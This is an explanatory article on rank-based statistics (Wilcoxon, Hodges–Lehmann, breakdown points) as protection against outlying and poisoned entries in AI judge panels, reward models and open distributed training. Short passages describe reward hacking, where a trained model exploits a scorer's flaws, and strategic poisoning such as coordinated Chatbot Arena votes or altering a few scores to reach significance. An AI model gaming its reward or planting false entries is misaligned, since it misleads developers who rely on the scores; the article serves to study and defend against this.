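# Rank-based transforms of score matrices as a defence against outlying and poisoned entries in AI training and evaluation

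## Score matrices, corrupted entries and ranks

A rank transform replaces each score in a specified set with its position in the order of that set, with 1 for the lowest. The scores 12, 90 and 40 become 1, 3 and 2, and the ranks would be the same if the 90 were 9,000. Statisticians use rank transforms to keep a few extreme measurements from deciding a result. These transforms matter for artificial intelligence because developers train and evaluate AI systems using large tables of scores, and some of those scores are badly wrong, either by accident or because somebody wanted a different result.

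A score matrix is a table with one row per rater and one column per item. Each entry is the score that one rater gave one item. A rater can be a person, a model or any other source of scores.

Human ratings are the most familiar case. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public record of about 1.7 million such votes on 129 models. Each vote compares only two models, so a matrix of votes is mostly empty.

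People are too slow to score every output of a model in training. Developers therefore train a reward model on human comparisons and use its scores to train the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, treat such scores as proxies for a true reward that developers can rarely write down. They count "verifiable" rewards as proxies too. A program that marks mathematics answers usually skips the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and the tests for computer code are never complete.

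The usual substitute for human evaluators is an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Individual judges have persistent biases, so evaluators often combine several. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses panels of three judges. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied juries drawn from a pool of 13.

The same kind of table arises when many machines train one model together. In the run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, each participant trained its own copy of a 72-billion-parameter model for a few steps and then sent in a compressed list of changes to the parameters. These lists form a matrix of updates, with one row per participant and one column per parameter. *MANDERA* (2021) describes a method that finds malicious machines by converting such a matrix to ranks. Detection matters because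 anyone could join the Covenant run, so its organisers could not be sure that every update was honest. Anyone could also join the run in *Agora* (2026), where 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

### Basic measures on a small matrix

Take five AI judges, J1 to J5, that score four items. J3 uses a ten-point scale and the others a hundred-point scale.

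| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| J2 | 82 | 74 | 65 | 40 |
| J3 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| J4 | 75 | 78 | 55 | 52 |
| J5 | 71 | 66 | 58 | 45 |

W's mean score is (80 + 82 + 9.0 + 75 + 71) / 5 = 63.4. The means for X, Y and Z are 59.2, 49.1 and 38.6. J3's scale distorts these means. J1 and J3 rank the items in the same order, but W and Z are 30 points apart in J1's scores and only 3 apart in J3's, so J1 has ten times as much effect on the difference between the means of W and Z.

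The median is the middle value when the scores are sorted. W's sorted scores are 9.0, 71, 75, 80 and 82, so its median is 75. Mean and median can differ even when every score is in range. If two of three judges find that an answer meets a requirement and the third disagrees, the scores 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67, which no judge gave. *DLawBench* compares the two rules on 168,383 observations from three-judge panels. On the two dimensions that require the most professional judgement, more than half of the observations would change by more than 0.05 if the mean replaced the median. The choice of rule therefore matters, but the comparison does not show which rule is closer to the truth.

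Ranking within each judge's row turns J1's scores of 80, 70, 60 and 50 into 4, 3, 2 and 1. J3's scores of 9.0, 8.1, 7.7 and 6.0 get the same ranks, which removes the difference in scale. J4 puts X above W, so its ranks are 3, 4, 2 and 1. Equal scores share the average of the positions they occupy, so 1.1, 1.1 and 3.2 get the ranks 1.5, 1.5 and 3. A normalised rank is a rank divided by the number of ranked entries plus one, so W's rank from J1 becomes 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Normalised ranks always lie between 0 and 1, which lets an analyst compare positions in sets of different sizes.

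An item's rank sum is the total of its ranks over all raters. For W it is 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 19, while X has 16, Y has 10 and Z has 5. Ordering items by rank sum is the Borda count from voting theory. An item's median rank is the middle of its five ranks when sorted, which is 4 for W.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest contamination fraction (the share of entries or raters that do not follow the honest distribution) that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of five scores it is 1/5, because a single extreme entry can move the mean by any amount. For the mean of n scores it is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, uses this one-entry argument to show that the mean is not robust. The median of five scores has a breakdown point of 3/5, because two extreme entries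 cannot move the middle value outside the range of the three honest ones.

A minority of false scores can still move the median within the range of the honest scores. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five AI jurors and states that, with two unreliable jurors, the result equals the median of the other three. That holds when the two bad scores fall on opposite sides of the honest ones. But with honest scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and two false scores of 1.0, the median of all five is 0.3, the highest honest score. Rank sums in the matrix above can only lie between 5 and 20, so nothing can push them arbitrarily far, and the breakdown point is of little use. The relevant measure for rank sums is how many raters it takes to change the order of the items.

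### Four sources of bad entries

Entries can be wrong because the noise is heavy-tailed, a fixed share of the values are arbitrary, raters coordinate or have their own aims, or a trained model searches for outputs that its scorer overrates. How much ranking helps depends on the cause.

With heavy-tailed noise, no entry is false, but extreme values are common enough to dominate averages. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the standard definition: a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. If two draws from such a distribution have a large sum, probably one is extreme and the other is ordinary.

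Whether AI data have heavy tails depends on the table. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found them consistent with light tails, apart from one ambiguous case. This is thin evidence about current reward models, but it counts against assuming that their scores have heavy tails. For training updates, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, trained a small language model on web text and found heavy tails in the noise of its gradients, the directions of change calculated from each batch of data. Their theory allows this noise to have infinite variance, in which case an average of many updates loses its usual guarantee of accuracy. The optimisers they defend keep the sign of each number and discard its size, which is similar to ranking but coarser.

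Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, describes data in which a fixed share of the entries is arbitrary. Each entry follows the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and some other distribution Q with probability ε, so its distribution is the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Q can be any distribution, and ε is called the contamination fraction.

Acharya and colleagues state this model for AI judges, with a separate fraction for each judge. A typical Q is a spike at zero, because the parser, the program that extracts the score, enters a zero when the judge's answer is malformed. Across their 13 judges this happened in 0.59% of cases on one benchmark and 3.38% on another. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual prompts. If one judge's score in a panel of five is recorded as zero a third of the time on items that deserve 80, the panel's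 mean falls by about 0.33 × 80 / 5 = 5.3 points on average.

Acharya and colleagues also prove that the mean's bias has no upper limit under any positive contamination, however large the panel. Their proof places the false scores further out as the panel grows, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more judges. This requires scores far outside the permitted scale, so a parser that rejects such scores would restore a limit, although it would still accept a false zero.

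According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the adversary in Huber's model does not know the honest data and can only add outliers. A stronger adversary inspects the sample first and then replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary values. Even against this stronger adversary, Kamath gives the median's error as at most on the order of 1/√n + ε when the honest data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and ε is below 1/3. More data shrink the 1/√n term but not ε. The remaining error matters when an evaluator ranks items, because even a small error can swap two items with close scores.

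Raters with their own aims exploit such openings. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that some of the machines sending updates to a shared model may know the whole system, work together and send any numbers they like. In the Covenant run, participants earned rewards for contributing, which gave them a reason to copy others' work. To guard against this, Lidin and colleagues tested whether each update improved the model more on its sender's assigned data than on other data. They also scaled updates relative to their median size so that no participant could dominate by sending very large ones. In a simulation on historical human votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred coordinated votes could shift a model's place in the Chatbot Arena ranking. A rank transform would not have helped there, because it limits extreme magnitudes and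 votes have no magnitude.

This kind of corruption is strategic, meaning that someone who knows the aggregation rule chooses false entries to produce a particular result. Random corruption consists of errors that do not depend on the other entries or on the result.

A model can exploit a scorer's weaknesses during training without anyone tampering with the matrix. Training makes highly scored outputs more frequent, so if the scorer overrates some poor outputs, those become more frequent too. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the score typically keeps rising while the actual quality stalls and then declines.

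A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why ranks are of little use when a flawed reward puts outputs in the wrong order. A model produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the model learns to produce only the output with the highest reward, its average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4. A rank transform preserves the order of the rewards, turning them into 2, 1 and 3, so the worst output stays on top and its lead of 0.02 over the best output grows to a full rank.

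Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a wrong reward has a negligible effect over a limited stretch of training if the output it is attached to is improbable enough. How improbable the output must be depends on how long the training lasts.

### One parsing error

Suppose now that J5 writes its score for Z as 45.00 and the parser loses the decimal point. The matrix receives 4500.

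| | Mean, correct | Mean, with error | Rank sum, correct | Rank sum, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 63.4 | 63.4 | 19 | 18 |
| X | 59.2 | 59.2 | 16 | 15 |
| Y | 49.1 | 49.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Z | 38.6 | 929.6 | 5 | 8 |

Z goes from last place to first by raw mean, with 929.6 against 63.4 for W. Within J5's row, Z rises from rank 1 to rank 4 and the other three items each drop by one. The rank sums become 18, 15, 9 and 8, so the order remains W, X, Y, Z. Any score above 71 would have had the same effect on the ranks as 4500, because 4 is the highest possible rank.

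Y's lead over Z shrinks from 5 to only 1. Other remedies could also have worked. Comparing median raw scores would still put Z last, because Z's median rises only from 45 to 50, and a check that rejects scores above 100 would have caught the error before aggregation.

An error inside the scale is harder to catch. The program behind the results in *No-Harm-Jury* would have counted an unreadable answer as 0.0 on every dimension, though this did not happen in the reported runs. If J5's score for W became 0 in the correct matrix, W would fall to rank 1 in that row and X would rise to rank 4. The rank sums would then be 16 for W and 17 for X, so X would win. The median rank would still put W first, with 4 for W and 3 for X. A rank transform limits how far one entry can move the total, but even a limited move can change the winner when two items are close.

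The erroneous 4500 left the order intact because it happened to fall on an item far from the top. But someone who plants a false entry can choose the item and the direction that do the most damage.

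## What classical rank statistics guarantee

Statisticians worked out how much protection ranks give long before anyone used AI judges. They mostly studied a simpler problem than a score matrix poses, which is how to tell whether one list of scores tends to be higher than another. An evaluator has this two-list problem whenever one judge scores answers from two language models.

Suppose a judge scores four answers from model A and four from model B, all to different prompts. Sorted together, the eight scores look like this:

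| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 48 | 55 | 59 | 62 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 81 |
| Model | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | B |

The mean is 58.75 for A and 70 for B. The evaluator wants to know whether B is better or was lucky with these four answers.

### One formula for three statistics

A simple linear rank statistic has the form

S = Σ cᵢ a(Rᵢ).

Here Rᵢ is the rank of score i among all N scores, a is a fixed function that never decreases, and cᵢ is a weight that does not depend on the scores. To compare models A and B, the evaluator sets cᵢ to 1 for B's answers and 0 for A's, so S is the sum of a(Rᵢ) over B's answers.

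With a(r) = r, S is the Wilcoxon rank sum. In the example it is 3 + 5 + 7 + 8 = 23. The method goes back to Frank Wilcoxon's *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945). According to van Zwet (2012), in *Erich Lehmann on rank methods*, statisticians at first expected a very serious loss of power from keeping only the ranks of the scores, and Wilcoxon was not very optimistic either.

The median statistic uses a(r) = 1 for ranks in the upper half and 0 for the rest. It counts how many of B's scores lie above the median of the pooled list, which is 3 here.

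The normal-scores, or van der Waerden, statistic uses a(r) = Φ⁻¹(r/(N + 1)), where Φ⁻¹(u) is the value that exceeds a share u of a standard normal distribution. This turns each normalised rank into the value expected at that position in normal data. B's ranks of 3, 5, 7 and 8 become −0.43, 0.14, 0.76 and 1.22, so S = 1.69.

Each choice of a is best for data of a certain shape. If the scores have density f and B's differ from A's by a small shift, the most powerful rank test for large samples uses −f′/f, evaluated at the distribution's u-quantile. *Jaroslav Hajek and Asymptotic Theory of Rank Tests* (Jurečková, 1995) credits this result to Hajek. For the normal density, −f′/f is proportional to x, which gives the normal scores. The logistic density has slightly heavier tails, and its function is the straight line 2u − 1, which gives the Wilcoxon test. The Laplace density has a sharp peak and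 even heavier tails, and its function is −1 below the middle and +1 above, which gives the median test. The best function puts less weight on extreme ranks as the tails get heavier.

Suppose that language model B is the same as A, except that with probability p it submits the better of two attempts. If A's scores have the distribution function F, B's have (1 − p)F + pF². According to Van Zwet, the statistician Erich Lehmann showed in 1953 that the Wilcoxon test is also the most powerful rank test for detecting such a difference when p is close to zero.

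### Invariance and bounded influence

Two properties of S follow from arithmetic alone, so they hold wherever the scores came from, even if someone planted some of them.

*Invariance.* Let g be an increasing function, so that x < y always implies g(x) < g(y). If the evaluator applies g to all N scores, their order stays the same. When no scores are equal, a score's rank is one plus the number of scores below it, so no rank changes. S depends on the scores only through their ranks, so S does not change. For example, taking logarithms of the eight scores, or converting them to a ten-point scale, leaves B's rank sum at 23.

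The proof requires the same g for every score in the pool. If one judge scored A's answers and a more generous judge scored B's, the pooled ranks would still reflect the difference in generosity.

*Bounded influence.* Write m for the number of A's scores and n for the number of B's. The Mann–Whitney count U is the number of pairs, one score from each model, in which B's score is higher. B's rank sum W and the count U differ only by a constant:

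W = U + n(n + 1)/2.

W and U differ by a constant because the rank of a B score equals the number of A scores below it plus its position among B's own scores, and those positions always add up to 1 + 2 + … + n. In the example, B's scores are higher than 2, 3, 4 and 4 of A's, so U = 13 and W = 13 + 10 = 23.

Changing one of B's scores by any amount, even to infinity, changes U by at most m, because the score takes part in only m of the mn comparisons and each comparison can change U by at most 1. By the same argument, changing one of A's scores changes U by at most n. As a share of all pairs, one B score can move the result by at most 1/n, which is 25 percentage points when B has four answers and 0.1 points when it has a thousand.

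Student's t-test, the standard test for comparing two means, has no such protection. It divides the difference between the means by an estimate of the random error in that difference. In the example the ratio is 1.68. Suppose a parser reads B's 81 as 8100. The difference between the means jumps from 11.25 to 2,016, but the outlier inflates the estimated error by a larger factor, so the ratio falls to 1.00 and B's advantage becomes harder to detect, even though the error was in B's favour. The rank sum stays at 23, since 81 was already the top score. More generally, Peracchi (1991) shows that if a test relies on an estimator without bounded influence, small changes in the distribution of the data can have arbitrarily large effects on its rate of false alarms and on its power.

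For other choices of a, one score can change S by at most a(N) − a(1). When a B score moves up, its own contribution to S rises by at most that much, and any B scores it overtakes lose a rank each, which can only reduce the gain. The limit is 1 for the median statistic, for any number of scores. For normal scores it is 2.44 with eight scores and 6.18 with a thousand, and it keeps growing slowly, so extreme entries can influence the normal-scores test more than the other two.

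The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has bounded influence but is not invariant to increasing transformations of the scores. Evaluators use it for paired data, such as two models' answers to the same prompts. It takes the difference between the scores in each pair, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. An increasing transformation can change the order of the differences. Suppose B beats A 96 to 90 on one prompt and loses 15 to 20 on another. The differences are +6 and −5, so the win gets the higher rank. After taking logarithms, they are +0.06 and −0.29, so the loss gets the higher rank. The test result therefore depends on whether six points near the top of a judge's scale mean more than five points near the bottom.

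### Why the null distribution does not depend on the shape of the data

The test uses the distribution of S under the null hypothesis that the two models' scores come from the same distribution. The labels A and B are then arbitrary, so every set of four ranks is equally likely to be B's. Of the 70 ways to choose four ranks out of eight, seven have a sum of 23 or more: one adds up to 26, one to 25, two to 24 and three to 23. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to B under the null hypothesis, is therefore 7/70 = 0.10.

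The calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so the p-value would still be 0.10 if the scores were normal, skewed or so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. Statisticians call such a test distribution-free. The scores need only be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. They do not have to be independent.

For larger samples, listing all the sets is impractical, but W is approximately normal with mean n(N + 1)/2 and variance mn(N + 1)/12. In the example these are 18 and 12. With the usual half-unit continuity correction, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.097, close to the exact 0.10 even with only eight scores.

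Small samples also limit how strong the evidence can be. With three answers per model there are only 20 possible sets of ranks, so the one-sided p-value can never be below 0.05, however large B's lead.

The standard tables assume that no two scores are equal, but ties are common because AI judges often give whole-number scores. The evaluator can still give tied scores their average rank and compare the resulting statistic with its values under all possible reassignments of those ranks to the two models. This test is also valid under exchangeability, but its null distribution depends on the pattern of ties.

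### Hajek's theorem for unequal distributions

If B really is better, the 70 sets are no longer equally likely. To calculate a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, an evaluator also needs the distribution of S in this case. The central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, does not apply directly, because ranks depend on each other. When one score moves up in rank, others move down.

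Lehmann proved in 1951 that the Wilcoxon statistic is approximately normal. Chernoff and Savage (1958), in *Asymptotic Normality and Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Test Statistics*, extended such results to more two-sample statistics, including normal scores. Hajek (1968), in *Asymptotic Normality of Simple Linear Rank Statistics Under Alternatives*, generalised them beyond two samples, allowing any weights cᵢ and a different distribution for each observation. This suits score matrices, where raters and items differ, and later work uses Hajek's theory to analyse whole matrices of ranks.

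Hajek's main tool is a projection. It replaces S with the closest possible sum of independent terms, each of which depends on only one of the observations. In the Wilcoxon case, the term for one of B's scores is essentially the share of A's distribution that lies below it. The central limit theorem applies to this sum, so what remains is to show that S is close to it. Take a as a function of the normalised rank and suppose that it has a bounded second derivative. Jurečková gives the bound as

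expected squared error ≤ (M/N) Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average weight and M depends only on a. When two groups are compared with weights of 0 and 1, the sum is mn/N, which is never more than N/4. The error therefore stays below M/4 however large N gets. The variance of S normally grows in proportion to N, so the error becomes negligible, unless the two groups hardly overlap.

To handle a less smooth function a, Hajek split it into a polynomial and a small remainder. He controlled the remainder with a second inequality, which holds for any independent observations with continuous distributions. It bounds the variance of S by 21 times the product of the largest (cᵢ − c̄)² and the sum of the squared deviations of a(1), …, a(N) from their average. Jurečková's statement of the resulting theorem requires that no small group of observations carries most of the weight and that the distributions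 lie close to one another.

This theory did not cover the median statistic, because its function jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle. Hajek's paper gives a counterexample showing that the theorem does not extend to functions with jumps. A year later, *Asymptotic Normality of Simple Linear Rank Statistics Under Alternatives II*, by Dupac and Hajek, removed the continuity requirement but imposed slightly stricter conditions on the distributions.

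Random corruption fits into this framework, because if some entries follow Huber's mixture of honest and arbitrary values, they have a different distribution and S can still be approximately normal. But the centre of S shifts, and the theorem does not correct this shift.

### The price of ranking

Relative efficiency compares how much data two tests need for the same chance of detecting the same small difference in large samples. For the Wilcoxon test relative to the t-test, when B's scores have the same distribution as A's apart from a shift, it is

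e = 12σ² (∫f²)²,

where f is the density of the scores and σ² their variance. For normal data, ∫f² = 1/(2σ√π), so e = 12σ² / (4πσ²) = 3/π, or 0.955. The t-test would need about 955 scores to do what the Wilcoxon test does with 1,000. For the median test the figure is 2/π, or about 0.64, as Mood computed in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests* in 1954.

The efficiency e can be lower than it is for normal data, but Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that it never falls below 0.864. It reaches this minimum when ∫f² is as small as possible for a given variance, which happens when the density f is an upside-down parabola. With a variance of 1, f(x) = 3(5 − x²)/(20√5) between −√5 and √5, and zero elsewhere. Then ∫f² is about 0.268 and e = 108/125 = 0.864. This density has no tails, as the textbook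 chapter *Classical Nonparametrics* points out. An evaluator who uses ranks without needing them therefore wastes at most about 14% of the data.

The possible gain has no upper limit, because a few extreme scores can make σ² arbitrarily large while hardly changing ∫f². If 90% of the scores come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% from a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3, the formula gives e = 1.37. If the wider distribution has a standard deviation of 10, e is about 7.3, so the t-test needs more than seven times as much data as the rank test.

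On such data, the t-test mainly loses power. A simulation in *Classical Nonparametrics* tested one-sample t intervals that should contain the true centre 95% of the time. With ten observations from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric and has extremely heavy tails, the intervals contained it 98.8% of the time. With the skewed lognormal distribution, they contained it only 83.9% of the time. Symmetric outliers thus make the t method too cautious, while skewed data can lead it to produce false alarms.

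Wilcoxon is a safer default than normal scores for tables that contain bad entries, because normal scores give a single extreme entry more influence. The Wilcoxon test can also be up to 6/π, or about 1.91, times as efficient as the normal scores test, a bound that *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* (2013) revisits. Normal scores do have a stronger guarantee relative to the t-test, since Chernoff and Savage showed that the normal scores test, a close variant of the van der Waerden test, is at least as efficient as the t-test for detecting a shift, whatever the distribution.

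The same figures apply when an evaluator chooses the best of several models by ranking all their scores in one list and picking the model with the highest rank sum. Lehmann found that the efficiency of this method relative to picking the highest mean is 3/π for normal data and never less than 0.864.

### The Hodges–Lehmann estimator

A rank test can show that B's scores tend to be higher, but an evaluator usually also wants to know by how much. *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1963) estimates this as the amount that must be subtracted from all of B's scores before the rank test shows no difference. For the Wilcoxon test, this is the median of all mn differences obtained by subtracting an A score from a B score, because shifting B's scores down by that amount leaves B ahead in half the pairs.

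The median of the 16 differences in the example is 11, close to the 11.25 difference between the means. If the parser turns 81 into 8100, the median rises to 11.5, while the difference between the means rises to 2,016. This median is as efficient an estimator relative to the difference between means as the Wilcoxon test is relative to the t-test, so the relative efficiencies of 0.955 and 0.864 also apply to it.

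For a single list of scores, the estimator is the median of the averages of all pairs. Its breakdown point follows from counting pairs. Suppose that a share e of the scores is corrupt and arbitrarily large. An average is safe only if both of its scores are honest, which is true for a share (1 − e)² of the pairs. The median of the averages stays within the honest range as long as more than half of them are safe, so it breaks down when

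(1 − e)² = 1/2, or e = 1 − 1/√2 = 29.3%.

In *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, Park, Kim and Wang (2019) derive exact small-sample formulas for the largest number of bad scores an estimator can tolerate without breaking down. The table uses the version of the estimator that also pairs each score with itself once.

| | Bad scores that break it, out of 5 | Out of 10 | Breakdown point for large samples | Efficiency for normal data |
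|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 2 | 4 | 29.3% | 0.955 |
| Median | 3 | 5 | 50% | 0.637 |

With five judges, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator tolerates one bad score, while the median tolerates two. With ten scores, the estimator tolerates three bad scores if self-pairs are included and two if they are left out.

No estimator that shifts along with its data can have a breakdown point above one half. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of course notes, proves this using a list in which half the scores lie near one value and half near a very distant one. Either half could be the uncorrupted one, so no estimator can stay close to the true value in both cases.

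For the difference between two models, the share of safe pairs is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the corrupt shares of the two lists. The limit is again 29.3% if both lists are equally corrupt, but 50% if only one is.

Tests also have breakdown points. One is the smallest fraction of contaminated scores that can hide a real difference of a given size, and another is the smallest fraction that can make a difference appear where none exists. For testing whether a distribution has a given centre, the sign test, which only counts the scores above that centre, is at least as resistant as the Wilcoxon test on both measures. As with the estimators, the more resistant test is less efficient for normal data.

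The Hodges–Lehmann estimator has two drawbacks for evaluators. It uses differences or averages of raw scores, so it is not invariant to how a judge stretches the scale. Its estimates for several models can also be inconsistent. Say model A always scores 50, B scores 50, 51 and 55, and C scores 50, 54 and 55. The estimated lead over A is 1 for B and 4 for C, which implies that C leads B by 3, but the direct estimate of that lead is 0. Lehmann's remedy was to fit one value per model to all the pairwise estimates by least squares. Here that gives B a lead of 2 over A and C a lead of 3, so C leads B by 1. The leads are now consistent, but the comparison of B and C depends on A.

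### What the proofs assume

Invariance and bounded influence hold for any table of numbers. The p-values, the normal approximation and the efficiency figures rest on further assumptions:

- The entries are independent. Hajek's theorem and the efficiency formula both use this.
- The entries are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. The exact p-value depends on it.
- Any corruption is random, not strategic.

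Exchangeability fails if two models are equally good on average but one is more erratic. If both models' scores are symmetric around the same centre, but A's hardly vary while B's vary a lot, B wins half of all pairs, so neither model is ahead. But U can vary more than the null formula implies, or less, depending on the sample sizes. In this extreme case, with large samples of equal size, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject about 11% of the time. It would reject about 21% of the time if A has four times as many answers as B, and about 1% if B has four times as many as A. A small p-value then shows that the distributions differ, but not that one model is better.

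The t-test handles unequal variances better than rank tests do. According to *Classical Nonparametrics*, its error rate is correct in large samples of equal size even if the variances differ, and Welch's version, which estimates the two variances separately, handles unequal sizes as well. Ranking can therefore be the worse choice when the scores have no extreme outliers and one model's scores vary more than the other's.

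The effect of corruption on the test depends on whether it treats the models alike. If a parser loses decimal points equally often in both models' scores, independently of everything else, the entries remain exchangeable and the p-value is still correct, however large the errors. Errors that favour one model can make the test misleading. Suppose that A and B are equal but 5% of B's scores are false and higher than all the others. B's expected share of wins rises from 50% to 52.5%. This is hard to notice in a small sample, but with about 720 answers per model the Wilcoxon test would declare B better about half the time, and more often with more data. Bounded influence limits the error in U, but random variation becomes smaller relative to that error as the sample grows.

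Someone who sees the scores first can change the result more by altering fewer of them. In the example with eight scores, p is 0.10. Raising B's 74 or 81 does not change p, because those scores are already higher than all of A's. Raising the 66 above A's top score lowers p to 0.057. Raising the 59 above it instead lowers p to 2/70, or 0.029, which most evaluators would call significant.

Correlated raters can make p-values too small even if everyone is honest. Suppose that five judges score the eight answers and agree perfectly. If the evaluator treats the result as 40 independent scores, B still wins 13/16 of the pairs, but the p-value falls from 0.10 to about 0.0003, even though the four extra judges added no information. With partial agreement, the error is smaller but still serious. If any two judges' ranks for the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the rank sum for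 five judges is about 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the formula assumes, and a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 17% of the time.

The evaluator can avoid this by combining the five judges' scores into one number per answer before testing. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep all 40 scores but reassign whole answers to the models when computing the null distribution, so that each answer's five scores stay together. Either way, the number of answers determines the strength of the evidence, and extra judges help only by making each answer's score more accurate.

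## Choosing which scores to rank against each other

The tests above compare two lists of scores from one judge. A score matrix has several raters and several items, so an evaluator must also decide which entries to rank against each other. The whole analysis takes six steps:

1. Check that every entry parsed correctly and lies within its rater's scale.
2. Choose the sets of scores within which to rank.
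3. Decide how to treat ties and missing entries.
4. Choose the function a that turns ranks into points.
5. Combine each item's points over the raters.
6. Test whether the differences between items could be due to chance.

The check comes first because ranking hides errors. Once ranking turns J5's misread 4500 into a 4, it looks like any correct top score. Keeping the raw answers also helps readers trace a strange score to its source. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard of language models, for example, shows every request and response.

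### Within raters, within items or over the whole matrix

Ranking within each rater's row suits most comparisons of items. The invariance proof assumed that the same increasing function g is applied to every score in a pool. When each row is its own pool, each rater can stretch the scale differently without changing any rank.

Ranking within each item's column compares the raters instead. In the matrix with the parsing error, J3 gets rank 1 on all four items, which exposes its shorter scale. J5 gets ranks 2, 2 and 3 on W, X and Y but 5 on Z, so its Z entry is worth checking. Analysts can search such a table for unusual raters, or look for groups of them in the eigenvectors of the raters' correlation matrix. Column ranks cannot be used to compare items, because every column contains the ranks 1 to 5 and adds up to 15.

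The evaluator can also rank all 20 entries together:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| J2 | 19 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| J3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| J4 | 16 | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| J5 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Sum | 71 | 60 | 40 | 39 |

The order is still W, X, Y, Z, but J3 has little influence on it. J3's scores take the four lowest ranks, so its score for W is only 3 ranks above its score for Z, compared with 12 for J1. The false score also does more damage, because it rises from rank 6 to rank 20, whereas within J5's row it could only rise from 1 to 4. Y's lead over Z falls from 17 to 1.

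Multiplying J3's scores by ten before ranking restores its influence. Its ranks become 19, 17, 14 and 6.5, and the sums become 77, 63, 37.5 and 32.5.

Whole-matrix ranking requires a common scale, but it keeps differences between raters that row ranks erase. This matters when raters score different items. Suppose one judge gives three poor answers 20, 15 and 10, while another gives three excellent ones 95, 90 and 85. Ranking within rows gives both sets 3, 2 and 1, so the best poor answer looks as good as the best excellent one.

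### Ties and missing entries

Giving tied items their average rank keeps the total of each row fixed. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, ranks models by Borda count and handles ties with the "tournament" variant, which gives an item one point for each item it beats and half a point for each tie. This score equals the item's average rank minus one, where the lowest item has rank 1. Breaking ties alphabetically would give some items an advantage no rater intended.

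AI judges produce many ties because they often choose from a few whole numbers. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score, but evaluators usually record only the most probable one. Two answers can both receive a 4 even if one had a 40% chance of a 5 and the other only 10%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the mean of this distribution works better than taking the most probable score, largely because it avoids ties.

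A few raters may account for most of the missing entries. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five AI judges each answered 10,000 requests, and parsing failed at most four times per judge. But Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet refused 76 and 39 requests, while the other three refused none.

Averaging the raw scores that remain is risky when raters use different scales. If J3's score for W were missing, W's mean would rise from 63.4 to 77 only because J3 uses a shorter scale.

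*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) uses ranks to handle missing scores. If a rater scored only some of the items, the method averages each item's rank over every complete order that agrees with the partial one. Suppose a rater puts item 1 above item 2 and did not score item 3. Item 3 could come first, second or third. If the top item gets rank 3, the average ranks over these three orders are 8/3 for item 1, 4/3 for item 2 and 2 for item 3.

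In general, suppose that a rater scored k of m items. Each unscored item is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 gaps around the scored ones, and r of these gaps lie below the item with rank r. That item's average rank is therefore

r + (m − k) × r/(k + 1) = r(m + 1)/(k + 1).

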